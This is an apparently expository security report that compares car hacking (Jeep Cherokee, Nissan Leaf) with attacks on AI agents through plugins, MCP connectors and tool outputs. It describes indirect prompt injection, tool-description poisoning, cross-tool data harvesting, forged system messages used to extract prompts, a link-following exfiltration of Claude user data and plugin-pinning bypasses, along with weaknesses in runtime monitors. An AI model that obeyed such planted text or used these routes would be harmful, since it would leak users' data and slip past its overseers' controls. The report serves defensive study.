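# Plugins, memory and tool connectors as routes to compromising safety-critical AI agents

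## Peripherals and core decisions in cars and in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it call tools and act on the results. Agents gain most of their abilities through plugins, connectors to outside services, and memory that lasts between sessions. These are peripheral integrations, meant to serve the main system but not to control it. The agent's core decision-making is the part that chooses which actions to take and with what parameters. An attacker who gains control of a peripheral integration may be able to steer those choices.

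Car makers faced this problem before AI developers did. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek reached a Jeep's steering and brakes through its entertainment unit. United Nations Regulation No. 155 now requires manufacturers to assess a vehicle's components and connections as possible entry points for attackers. Much of the vocabulary car engineers developed also applies to AI agents.

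### Control computers on a shared wire

Small computers called electronic control units (ECUs) run most of a modern car. *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) lists the engine, transmission, brakes, airbags, lights and locks among the systems that ECUs control. The units have to exchange data. For example, when the airbags deploy, the airbag controller can send the engine controller a request to shut off the fuel pump, which lowers the chance of a leak. Separate wires between every pair of units would be heavy and expensive, so manufacturers connect them through a shared network, the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, which Bosch began developing in 1983.

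A message on this bus, called a frame, is short and has a fixed layout. It has an identifier of 11 or 29 bits, which usually marks the type of message (such as vehicle speed), then a length field, at most eight bytes of content in the classic version, and a checksum that catches transmission errors. Every unit on the bus can read every frame and send any frame, and the basic format has no field that proves who sent it. A speedometer that receives a speed message therefore cannot verify that it came from the braking system.

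Wagner, Basels and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAIBA* that the designers assumed a physically isolated vehicle and did not aim for security. Several vendors are now adopting an industry standard, AUTOSAR SecOC, under which the sender uses part of the content field (28 bits, for example) for a tag that it computes with a secret key. This keeps out an attacker who has only attached a device to the wires. But the units share the key, so an attacker who has taken over one legitimate unit can still pose as another.

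The head unit, the computer behind the entertainment and navigation screen, has ordinary reasons to be on the car's internal network. Foster and Koscher describe a radio that adjusts its volume to the car's speed and makes the clicking sound of the turn signal, which a relay used to produce. Head units also increasingly have Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or cellular links. A computer that plays no part in braking can therefore be connected both to the outside world and to the network that the brakes use. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US road safety regulator, similarly warns that an add-on device that only collects fleet data could, in a badly protected vehicle, become a proxy for influencing safety-critical systems.

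Growing message traffic led manufacturers to divide the vehicle network into several buses connected by gateways, which control which messages may pass from one bus to another. This division can also improve security. NHTSA recommends strict whitelists, under which a gateway forwards only the kinds of message on a list. Such a gateway could pass speed readings to the radio but block all messages from the radio toward the brakes.

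### One pass through the agent's loop

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) divides an agent into a language model, a system prompt that sets its role, a set of tools described in plain language, and conventional code that carries data between the model and the tools. Developers often call that code the runtime or the harness.

A tool connector is the software through which an agent reads from or acts on an outside service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tools. The project reported in July that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the specification, a connector publishes each tool's name, a description of what the tool does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it accepts (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). One example in the specification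 is a weather tool whose only required input is a location.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how the loop handles a simple request to document next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime first assembles the context, which is all the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. The context contains the system prompt, the request, the descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools, and any relevant memory, such as where the user lives. The model then proposes a call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to pass to it. The call has no effect outside the model until the runtime parses and executes it. The runtime then appends the weather service's answer to the context.

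The model then reads the whole context again, including the forecast, and proposes a second call to write the figures into the spreadsheet. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps. During the loop, the runtime may also save something to memory, such as a preference or a summary of a long session, which a later session can load into its context.

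The same loop can control machines. In the robot software described in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), navigation and manipulation are in the same flat list as all the other tools. The software limits the model to a single call each turn, since nobody can be sure in advance what a physical action will lead to.

The text in an agent's context comes from sources that deserve different amounts of trust. For coding agents, *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) classes the user's request and the developer's instructions as trusted, and the contents of project files and the output of commands as untrusted. The model reads all of it together, and indirect prompt injection exploits this. Someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be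 worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system, because the system will read the CV anyway.

### When a behaviour is safety-critical

NHTSA defines a car's safety-critical control systems as those that can apply control inputs to steering, throttle or brake. A forged command to a traction control actuator, for example, could apply the brakes. NHTSA's guidance also covers messages whose effect is indirect, such as estimates of the car's speed. A forged estimate could cause controllers that rely on it to treat a moving car as stationary.

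Unlike cars, agents have no fixed list of safety-critical parts, because the same model may draft a letter in one session and deploy code in the next. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) instead sort deployments by the likely consequences of failure. The top tier covers uses where failure could cause irreversible harm, such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. The next covers uses where the harm would be significant but recoverable, such as deploying code and managing financial accounts, and scheduling ranks lower.

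Together, the two approaches suggest treating an agent's behaviour as safety-critical when a wrong action, or a right action with a wrong value, could cause serious harm, either directly or through another system that depends on it. This depends as much on the setting as on the tool. For example, writing to a spreadsheet becomes safety-critical when a pump controller takes its set-points from that spreadsheet.

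### Three kinds of isolation

Isolation is an enforced limit on how one component can influence another, and it has to hold even after an attacker has taken over the first component. A line in the system prompt that tells the model to distrust suspicious text is not isolation, because such guidance works only through the model and later text in the context can override it, as Pirch and colleagues note. Labels don't provide isolation either, since an MCP connector can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files. In a March post on such labels, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project directs developers who need a guarantee to network controls or sandboxing.

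The word still covers several different protections, and a product can have one of them without the others.

**Isolation of code**, or sandboxing, limits what a connector's program can access on the computer that runs it. IronClaw, one of four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, uses a closed environment for tools that it calls directly. There, the tools can reach only files in the agent's workspace and contact only listed addresses. Tools that IronClaw reaches through an MCP server do not run in this environment.

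**Isolation of permissions** limits which calls an agent can carry out. It usually relies on a runtime monitor, ordinary software that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. In CapScope, a system built by Bouras and colleagues, the runtime sets what a task may read, write and execute before the agent opens any project file. It keeps those permissions outside the context, where planted text cannot alter them. The model may still follow a planted instruction and propose a call, but the monitor refuses it if the permission is missing. This protection does not replace a sandbox, because permission to run a project's tests is also permission to run whatever code the tests load, and the monitor does not inspect that code.

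**Isolation of influence** limits how far content from one component can change which action the model chooses or the values it fills in. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that tools should extend what an agent can do "without taking over how it decides". Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation of this kind in any of the four agents they examined. When the model calls tools one after another, their results stay in the same context, so one tool's output can shape the next tool's instructions.

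Even a perfect sandbox does not prevent this last problem, because the connector must still be allowed to return text. Suppose the weather connector's code cannot read a file, start a program or contact anything except the forecast service, and the agent also has a tool for setting the heating in a greenhouse. An attacker who controls the connector adds a sentence to the forecast, written to look like a notice from the greenhouse's owner, asking for the lowest setting overnight. The runtime appends the forecast to the context, the model processes it, and the model may well propose a call to the heating tool.

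Permissions help here only if the task doesn't need the heating tool or if the rules restrict the temperature. The attacker also may not need an instruction, because a false forecast of a warm night could produce the same call, much as a forged speed reading can mislead a car's controllers.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a connector should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other connectors. This protects the user's data from the connector, but it does not protect the model from what the connector returns, because the host application gathers context from all of them. Two connectors that cannot communicate directly may still affect each other through the model that reads both. For this reason, the project's March post treats risk as a property of the session, so the safety of a tool that searches email depends on which other tools the agent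 has.

### How far the comparison holds

| In the car | In the agent | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Head unit | Tool connector | Serves the user and deals with the outside world; has no intended control over safety-critical actions |
| CAN bus | Context | Brings together material from many sources, without dependable proof of origin |
| Gateway | Runtime monitor | Lets some messages or calls through and blocks others, by fixed rules |
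| Brake controller | Consequential tool | Turns a message or call into an effect in the world |

The model itself has no counterpart in the table. An attacker who controls the head unit can forge a frame, which goes directly to the brake controller unless a gateway intervenes. An attacker who controls a connector typically cannot call the heating tool and has to induce the model to call it, so the call is genuine. Stronger sender authentication, which car makers are adding to CAN, would only confirm, correctly, that the call came from the model. Security engineers call a component in this position a confused deputy, because it is induced to use its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The monitor also differs from the gateway, which can stop a message before it reaches the critical network, whereas the monitor acts after the model has read everything.

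The main limit of the comparison is that cars and AI agents use different message formats. In a CAN frame, the identifier determines the type of message, and the content occupies a fixed place. If an attacker alters the content of a speed message, a correctly working receiver may read a false speed, but it will not read an order to brake. A gateway can therefore filter messages by identifier without interpreting what they mean for the car.

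An agent's context contains both instructions and data as text. Developers can mark some passages as data, but the marks are also text, and nothing forces the model to respect them. David C contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can submit a query in a form that prevents the engine from treating a user's input as a command. He doubts that anyone will find an equally complete remedy for language models, which only predict the next piece of text from the text so far.

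Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares prompt injection with an old weakness in the telephone network. Control signals used to travel on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s, a new signalling system stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. A model's context has no separate channel for commands, although some designs try to build one around the model by separating planning from untrusted content.

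Fixed formats can partly restrict what a tool passes to an agent. MCP lets a tool declare the structure of its results, and in one of the specification's weather examples the temperature and humidity must be numbers. Those fields can hold false values, but they cannot hold text. However, the same example has a field for weather conditions that accepts any text, and the specification recommends that tools also return structured results as plain text for compatibility with older software.

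The model's proposed calls are easier to check than its inputs because a call, rather like a frame on a car's network, has a fixed structure. It consists of a tool's name and values that a schema can constrain. A runtime monitor can check that a heating command lies between 5 and 25 degrees, but it cannot determine from the command whether the model chose 5 because of the weather or because of an instruction in the forecast's text.

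## How attackers went from the entertainment unit to the steering and brakes

### From a cable in the car to a phone call

In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego sent their own messages on the CAN bus of a production car. They could falsify the speedometer, stop the engine, and engage or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics replied that the attack needed physical access, and that anyone with that access could cut the brake lines.

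A year later, the same groups responded with *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues), which describes several ways into a moderately priced sedan that did not require the attacker to plug anything into it. They altered a song file so that it played normally on a PC but made the car's media player send CAN messages of their choosing. A flaw in the hands-free Bluetooth software let a paired phone run code on the telematics unit, the computer that handles the car's cellular connection. They also took over that unit by calling the car and playing a sound that encoded the attack. Every flaw they exploited gave them complete control of the vehicle's systems.

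Attackers could get from the media player to the brakes because of how the manufacturer had connected the car's networks. The sedan had several CAN buses, and a few control units bridged them. An attacker on one bus could reprogram a bridge by sending it new software over that bus, which was the manufacturer's intended way of updating the units. Compromising any unit on any bus was therefore enough to reach the others. Checkoway and colleagues had earlier thought that manufacturers separated the buses for security, but industry experts told them that the reasons were often bandwidth and ease of integration.

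### The Jeep Cherokee

The university teams did not name the car or publish the attacks in detail. In 2012, Miller and Valasek attacked a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius through a physical connection and published the details. The industry again objected that they had been inside the cars. They then compared the designs of many vehicles and picked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which had many outside connections, a simple internal network, and computer-controlled features such as automatic parking. Its head unit was connected to both of the car's CAN buses.

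Valasek and Miller (2015) describe the full attack in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*. The head unit's main processor ran a service that its programs used to exchange requests. The service also accepted connections from outside the car without a password, and one of its functions was designed to run any command it received. The researchers could therefore take over the processor without exploiting a subtle programming error.

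They first reached the service through the car's paid Wi-Fi hotspot, which had a range of about 32 metres. Then they found that it was also reachable over the cellular connection. The carrier, Sprint, let any device on its network contact any other, so Valasek could reach the Jeep in St Louis from Pittsburgh. One scan of the network found almost 2,700 vehicles with the same service exposed. From the small number of duplicates in the scan, the pair estimated that 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable, an estimate that turned out to be low.

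At this stage the attackers could follow the car's location, change the radio volume and fan speed, and put a picture on the screen. They could not control the brakes, because the main processor had no direct access to either CAN bus. A second chip on the same circuit board handled all CAN traffic. The main processor could command this chip to send certain messages, mostly with fixed content, but there was no command for sending an arbitrary one.

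Valasek and Miller next replaced the second chip's software. The main processor could install updates on the chip, which did not check for a digital signature showing that they came from the manufacturer. Updates normally required a USB stick, but the researchers found a way to install them without one. Their modified software forwarded any message from the main processor to either bus. Installing it took about 25 seconds and restarted the head unit, which might have alerted a driver. The researchers spent several weeks learning how the chip's software and its link to the main processor worked, longer than they spent on any other part of the project.

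The effects of the attack depended on the type of message the researchers sent. Ordinary messages circulate whenever the car is running, and by forging them the researchers could operate the turn signals and door locks and falsify the engine speed on the dashboard. Diagnostic messages, which mechanics use for tests and repairs, are more powerful. The researchers could use them to kill the engine or to start a procedure for bleeding the brakes, during which the brakes did not work. Most control units ignore diagnostic messages once the car is moving faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour, so these attacks worked only at low speed unless an attacker could also forge the speed reading that the units relied on.

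The Jeep's parking assistance turns the wheel in response to ordinary messages, but it switched off when forged messages contradicted the real ones. The researchers therefore had to silence the parking module first with a diagnostic message, so the low-speed limit applied here too. A similar check protected the automatic brakes, because the brake controller turned collision prevention off when it received contradictory messages. The Toyota Prius had no such check, and flooding its network with forged requests had been enough to apply the brakes. The Jeep's receiving units thus partly limited the attack, since they could detect contradictory messages even though they could not identify the sender.

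The transmission attack was more serious at speed. CERT/CC's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a security notice that draws on WIRED's report, states that the researchers disabled the transmission remotely and that the driver had to stop and restart the car to recover. New Mobility News' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* reports that this happened on a highway. The CERT/CC notice and the technical paper both report that the engine and brake attacks worked at lower speeds. The notice adds that the researchers could at that time take over the steering only in reverse.

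In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) refers to control of "steering and braking at speed" after some further research. The 2015 paper does not support applying that description to the original remote attack.

### The recall and what Miller concluded

The researchers told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014, about the replaceable software in March 2015, and about the cellular route in May. The company released a patch on 16 July. WIRED published its article on 21 July, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles three days later. Sprint also blocked the traffic the attack depended on. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no real-world case of anyone unlawfully hacking one of its vehicles.

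The patch closed the services that had been listening for connections. Valasek and Miller did not study it closely, but found that the car no longer accepted incoming connections. Neither they nor CERT/CC report any change to the second chip, so the published evidence shows only that the remote entry point was closed. CERT/CC called such updates necessary but insufficient. Several years before UN Regulation No. 155, it urged manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and communication units, or at least to limit access carefully.

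Miller later identified the second chip, which he calls a gateway, as the decisive weakness. If it had verified new software, he doubts that he and Valasek would have continued. They would probably have published an attack on the head unit without showing any physical effect. In 2016, researchers at Keen Security Lab in China found the same weakness in a Tesla Model S. Its gateway blocked the head unit from sending CAN messages directly, so they reprogrammed the gateway. Tesla then added signature checks. Miller did not know how many other manufacturers had added them, or how many had a gateway between the head unit and the steering at all, because companies did not publish this information.

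Miller also thought that a car should warn the driver when it detects an attack and perhaps disable the features that are easiest to abuse, such as some forms of driver assistance. He and his research partner had attacked the Jeep successfully hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times, but the car never sent Chrysler a report or took any significant defensive action. He thought carmakers could fix this without new inventions, since office networks already used all of the relevant techniques.

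### The Nissan Leaf, ten years later

At the Black Hat Asia conference in 2025, researchers from PCAutomotive, a Hungarian security firm, presented an attack on a Nissan Leaf built in 2020, which had much of the protection that the Jeep had lacked. *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf*, by Evdokimov and Motspan, lists ten flaws, eight of which have their own numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The team developed the attack on a test bench made from parts bought on eBay and at a scrapyard in Budapest.

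The attackers got in through Bluetooth. The head unit's hands-free software copied parts of a phone's message into a fixed-size area of memory without properly checking their length. An overlong message overwrote neighbouring memory and let the attackers run their own code with full administrative rights. The attacker had to be near the car, and someone had to open the menu for adding a new phone, but pairing then needed nothing more from the driver. The researchers suggested that jamming the radio signal might lead a driver to open that menu.

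The attackers needed to be close to the car only once. A flaw in the main processor's start-up checks, which other researchers had published in 2017, let them alter the system so that their code survived a restart. The head unit could also reach the internet through the car's cellular unit. Its firewall restricted outgoing connections but did not filter the lookups that translate internet names into addresses. The attackers hid their control channel in those lookups, which let them operate the head unit from anywhere.

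As in the Jeep, a second chip stood between the main processor and the CAN bus. The main processor could send messages through it and choose their content, but only for message types on an approved list. The researchers looked into replacing the chip's software, as Miller and Valasek had done, and found that the chip checked signatures both when it received an update and when it started up.

So they left the software in place and attacked the way it handled requests. The chip accepted many kinds of request from the main processor, and the code for one of them had a memory error much like the one in the Bluetooth software. A malformed request let the attackers run code on the chip and send any CAN message they liked. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32058* (2026), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical (9.3 out of 10) and identifies Bosch as the unit's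 maker.

The Leaf had one more barrier, a separate gateway between the head unit's bus and the others. It used the kind of whitelist that NHTSA recommends. But for four of the other buses, including those for the chassis and driver assistance, the list allowed a block of 256 identifiers that covered the diagnostic commands the researchers needed. They learned those commands by buying Nissan's diagnostic equipment and recording what it sent. Once they controlled the second chip, they did not need to attack the gateway, because its rules let their messages through. The researchers list this filtering as one of the ten flaws.

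They could then operate the mirrors, door locks, horn, wipers and lights, and turn the steering wheel through the driver-assistance unit. New Mobility News reports that the steering attack worked when the car was parked and when it was moving, but that the attackers could not control the throttle or brakes. It does not give the car's speed. The team also tracked the car and recorded conversations inside it.

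It is unclear whether the flaws have been fixed. PCAutomotive reported them to Nissan in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them the following January and began planning countermeasures. When the researchers approached Bosch in September 2024, Bosch replied that Nissan had not told it about the vulnerabilities. After the presentation, Nissan declined to describe specific countermeasures, and PCAutomotive said it had no indication of a patch. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-20888 · Bosch · Infotainment System Ecu*, an entry in a vulnerability database, lists no fixed version for the flaw in the second chip. A manufacturer can repair cars without announcing it, so the lack of a listed fix is weak evidence that the flaw remains.

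### Most attacks stop at the head unit

The researchers who attacked the Jeep and the Leaf reached physical control, but taking over only the head unit is much more common. At Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks on vehicle technology, competitors made 30 attempts on the first day of the 2026 event. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that they revealed 37 previously unknown flaws and earned $516,500. Sixteen attempts targeted entertainment systems, and the rest targeted electric vehicle chargers. Thirteen of the sixteen succeeded: five on an Alpine unit, five on a Kenwood, two on a Sony, and one on Tesla's system through its USB port.

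None of the thirteen results includes control of the steering or brakes. The entries aimed only to run code on the entertainment system, so they are weak evidence of whether the cars' internal separations would have stopped an attacker from going further. Given the success rate, designers of the rest of the car should assume that a capable attacker can take over the entertainment system.

Criminals also use head units for purposes unrelated to driving. Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car* describes malware that the company found in June 2026 on DoFun Android head units. The malware arrived through the unit's own updater, a legitimate system app that could install new programs. Download addresses in the report contain dates from November 2024 to June 2026, which suggests that the campaign had run for well over a year. Kaspersky calls it the first documented case of malware that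 reached head units by a route specific to such devices.

The attackers used the malware to commit advertising fraud and to turn the units into proxies, which relay other people's internet traffic so that it appears to come from the car. Kaspersky attributes the malware with high confidence to the MoYu Group, which has links to a large network of infected consumer devices called BADBOX. ThaiCERT's *Malware Hijacks Android Car Head Units* (2026) states that the malware was not meant to control vehicles directly. The vendor told Kaspersky that it had fixed the security problems.

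The malware still warrants some caution because it could download and run any code its operators chose. They could have changed its purpose without infecting the units again. But to affect how a car drove, they would have needed a path from the head unit to its driving controls, and Kaspersky reports no attempt to find one.

### A barrier that the exposed side can rewrite

| | Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Nissan Leaf, 2025 |
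|---|---|---|
| Way in | Service open to the cellular network, without a password | Memory error in Bluetooth software; later control over the internet |
| Limit on the main processor | Could request only certain CAN messages, mostly with fixed content | Could request only message types on an approved list |
| Way past the second chip | Replaced its unsigned software | Exploited a memory error in its handling of requests |
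| Gateway beyond the head unit | None; the head unit was on both buses | Present, but let diagnostic commands through |
| Steering | At low speed | Parked and moving; speed not reported |
| Brakes | Disabled at low speed | Not reached |

In the Jeep, a second chip separated the entertainment system from the controls. While that chip ran its original software, an attacker on the main processor had no direct way to send a steering command. But the chip's restrictions existed only in that software, and the main processor, the part most exposed to attackers, could replace it. The bridges in the 2011 sedan and the gateway in the Tesla had the same defect, and a diagram showing where the barrier sat in any of these cars would not have revealed it.

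Signature checks on the Leaf's chip removed that defect, but the attackers still got through. A chip that isolates one network from another has to read input from the exposed side, and an error in the code that reads it can let an attacker take control of the chip without changing its stored software. In the Jeep, Valasek and Miller noticed apparent memory errors in the code that the second chip used to read messages from the main processor. They thought the code was fragile because its designers had trusted the sender, but they never tested the errors because replacing the software was easier. Signature checks would have made the Jeep attack harder, perhaps hard enough to stop two researchers, but they would not have fixed errors of this kind.

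The Leaf's gateway failed differently. Attackers didn't have to compromise it, because its rules allowed diagnostic commands from the entertainment system. Those commands are among the most powerful messages in a car, so allowing them removed much of the protection that the whitelist appeared to offer.

Attackers in these cases repeatedly used maintenance functions, including the update routes for the sedan's bridges and the Jeep's second chip, the Leaf's diagnostic commands and the DoFun updater. Each gave a mechanic or manufacturer a legitimate way to change or test parts of the car, and each could be used from somewhere an attacker could reach. An analysis that covers only the messages sent during normal driving would miss these functions.

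An AI agent's runtime monitor could fail in the same ways. If the agent's own tools can edit the file that holds the monitor's rules, the agent has the Jeep's weakness, however good the rules are. A monitor whose code mishandles a malformed tool call could fail like the Leaf's second chip. A rule that permits a general-purpose administration tool because repairs occasionally require it resembles the block of identifiers that the Leaf's gateway let through.

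## How plugins and tool connectors influence an agent's decisions

A connector affects an agent in several ways, and an attacker may need only one of them. The model reads the descriptions of its tools before calling any of them, and it reads the results afterwards. Some connectors and plugins also run code on the user's computer. Many have permissions that the user approved once and that may have expanded since.

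### Tool descriptions

The model can't see a tool's code, so it chooses between tools by their names, descriptions and inputs. Tool-description poisoning means writing a tool's description so that it steers the model. In the simplest form, the description contains hidden instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious MCP servers that use such instructions to leak sensitive data and that an agent cannot distinguish from legitimate ones. The attack can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool, because the tool's description is already in the context.

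A tool's description can also mislead a model without containing anything that looks like an attack. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Liao and Cui (2025) built malicious tools and described them as helpers for genuine ones. For example, one genuine tool finds financial news but needs a company's stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple. The researchers added a tool described as converting company names into tickers. Agents called it before the news tool, even when the underlying model could have supplied the ticker itself.

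A tool in this position can change the result of the task. One tool, described as preparing YouTube searches, could replace the user's search terms. Another, described as validating financial data, raised the stock prices passing through it by 10%.

A malicious tool can also collect data from other tools, which the researchers call cross-tool harvesting. The two agent frameworks they studied, LangChain and LlamaIndex, do not let one tool read another's results directly. But the model has all the results in its context and fills in the inputs for each call, so a malicious tool can describe an input in a way that leads the model to include the data the attacker wants. One tool was described as checking whether a location was correctly formatted, but its inputs also included the user's current location. Agents supplied that location whenever they had it.

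To measure how common the problem was, Li and colleagues wrote a program that generated a malicious tool to target each of 66 real tools and tested each pair in an agent running GPT-4o. The program made five attempts to get the agent to call the malicious tool before the real one, and five to get it to call the malicious tool afterward. The agent called the malicious tool in 50 of the 66 cases (75%). The malicious tool harvested data in 48 cases and corrupted inputs or results in 45.

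A tool counted as vulnerable if one attempt in five succeeded, which is a low threshold, but for at least half of the 50 tools, all five attempts succeeded when the companion ran first. The main limitation is that the agent already had the malicious tool, so the study measures what happens after a developer has installed one. The model is also old by now. The researchers report that models with stronger reasoning were usually more susceptible, because they were better at inferring how the companion related to the real tool.

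Existing defences made little difference. On a sample of ten tools, the agent called the malicious companion before the real tool in 78% of attempts without any defence, and in 60% to 77% with one of four defences in place. With so few attempts, some of these differences could be due to chance. A detector that searches tool outputs for planted instructions can be expected to perform poorly, because the companion's outputs contained only plausible data. Filtering out unnecessary tools worked best overall, but it sometimes removed the real tool too, and a description that called the malicious tool "necessary" could defeat it.

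Reviewing descriptions before installation does not solve the problem either. Both frameworks let a tool load its description from a remote server when it starts, so the model may read different text from what the reviewer approved. Legitimate developers also write descriptions telling the model that it must always use their tool, so forceful wording is weak evidence of an attack.

### Tool outputs

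A tool's results can also include planted instructions even if the connector itself contains no malicious code, because it may fetch a web page, message or review that someone else wrote.

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 plugins that more than 10,000 websites use to add AI chatbots. Each message to a chatbot's model carries a role label, such as "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person typing and "tool" for tool results. Model providers train models to give system messages the most authority and tool results the least. This training can help only if the plugin labels messages correctly.

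Fifteen of the 17 plugins could copy text from the website into the chatbot's context without separating the owner's text from customers' reviews and comments. Seven inserted this text as system messages, so a customer's review had the same label as the owner's instructions.

The researchers checked whether real chatbots were exposed by asking them about complaints that customers had already posted, so they didn't have to plant anything. They randomly picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin, and 13 of the shops' chatbots answered with details from the reviews.

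The researchers tested the attack on their own copy of a chatbot for a water-bottle shop. A comment on a product page contained an instruction to search the web for a rival brand. The attack succeeded if the chatbot ran that search and showed the links when asked an ordinary question about the product. The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with ten runs for each configuration. With a basic system prompt, the attack worked in about 40% of runs when the plugin appended the page's text to the system prompt, and in 13% when it labelled the text as a tool result. A stricter system prompt lowered these rates to about a third of runs and 6%, respectively.

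Individual models differed widely from these averages. When the plugin appended the text to a basic system prompt, six models never ran the planted search, while four ran it at least nine times out of ten. The vulnerable models were mainly the larger and more advanced ones, which Kaya and colleagues attribute to these models' greater ability to follow instructions in a system prompt. All 11 models are at least a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but using a better model does not fix a plugin that mislabels its input.

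Eight plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, did not check the conversation history that the visitor's browser sent with each new message. An attacker could therefore add forged messages to the history, in most cases including system messages. On 300 live sites, asking the chatbot for its confidential system prompt worked 1% of the time, but a forged system message raised this to 56%.

In their own test environment, the researchers also took control of a tool that notifies staff on Slack when a customer mentions certain topics. They made the chatbot post a link of their choice to a channel the whole organisation could read. Stricter system prompts did not prevent this. Attack success rates fell by 40% to 75% when the team rewrote the tools' instructions to forbid such changes.

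The developer of the most popular plugin moved the conversation history to its own servers within about two months of the researchers' report. Another widely used plugin remained vulnerable because some of its workflows depend on editing past messages, though it now logs a warning. Neither developer had fixed the problem with planted reviews.

General-purpose assistants can leak more because they often hold private data. In July, Willison (2026) described an attack by Ayush Paul on the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages. The tool could open links on pages it had already fetched. On his own website, Paul told Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time, so he could read the user's details from the sequence of addresses Claude requested. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Willison explains that Claude's chat application has access to such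 details through its memories of past conversations.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It then stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages, which closes this channel even if a website misleads the model.

The case also shows why a tool that only reads can still leak data. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* makes the same point about custom connectors for ChatGPT's research feature, which had to offer exactly two functions, search and fetch. Each search query goes to whoever runs the connector, so an agent can send data from one source to another just by searching. The Next Web explains that the dangerous combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" arises when an agent can read private data, takes in text from untrusted sources and can pass information to outsiders. An agent can acquire all three from connectors that are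 each harmless alone.

### Plugin code and updates

A plugin that runs on the user's computer can do damage without influencing the model. *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report from the security company AIR, points out that plugins for coding agents inherit the permissions of the person running the agent. Malicious code in a plugin can therefore reach the same files and internal systems as that person.

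Plugin marketplaces had tried to prevent this by pinning. A reviewer examines one version of a plugin, and the marketplace records its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code. The agent should then install only that snapshot, even if the plugin's owner later turns malicious or loses control of the repository where the code is stored. AIR had earlier reported taking over 925 skills, a related type of plugin, by seizing their repositories.

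Plugin4Shell defeated pinning in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, the four most widely used coding agents. The agents requested the pinned snapshot but did not check what they received. Git, the system that stores the code, lets a developer give a branch (a line of development) almost any name, including one identical to the commit hash that identifies a snapshot. When a name matched both, Git used the branch. Anyone who controlled the repository could therefore substitute different code, and the agent would install it and report that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI fetched the correct snapshot, but a naming trick at a later step had the same result.

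An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could compromise a victim who had that plugin, even if it was reviewed, pinned and from a trusted marketplace. The victim did not have to click on anything. The remedy is a short check, after the download, that the installed code matches the pinned hash.

According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), as of 21 September Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Marketplaces could not fully protect users of unpatched agents. They could restrict plugins to hosts that forbid names resembling hashes, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not help with Gemini CLI.

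The Jeep's second chip accepted new software without checking for a signature. The coding agents had a reference to check against but skipped the comparison. Even a correct comparison covers only the code that the user installs. Many connectors run on their vendor's servers, where the vendor can change the code, the tools and their descriptions without the user installing anything.

### Permissions that grow after approval

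*Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, by the security firm PromptArmor, covers 2,517 connectors that were already available in Claude and ChatGPT. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, 931 of them (37%) changed in some way.

Some coverage reported this as a change in permissions. Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, has a headline stating that a third of connectors had their permissions changed. The original figure also includes new tools, rewritten descriptions, different inputs and other changes. PromptArmor's narrower counts are:

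| Change over six weeks | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
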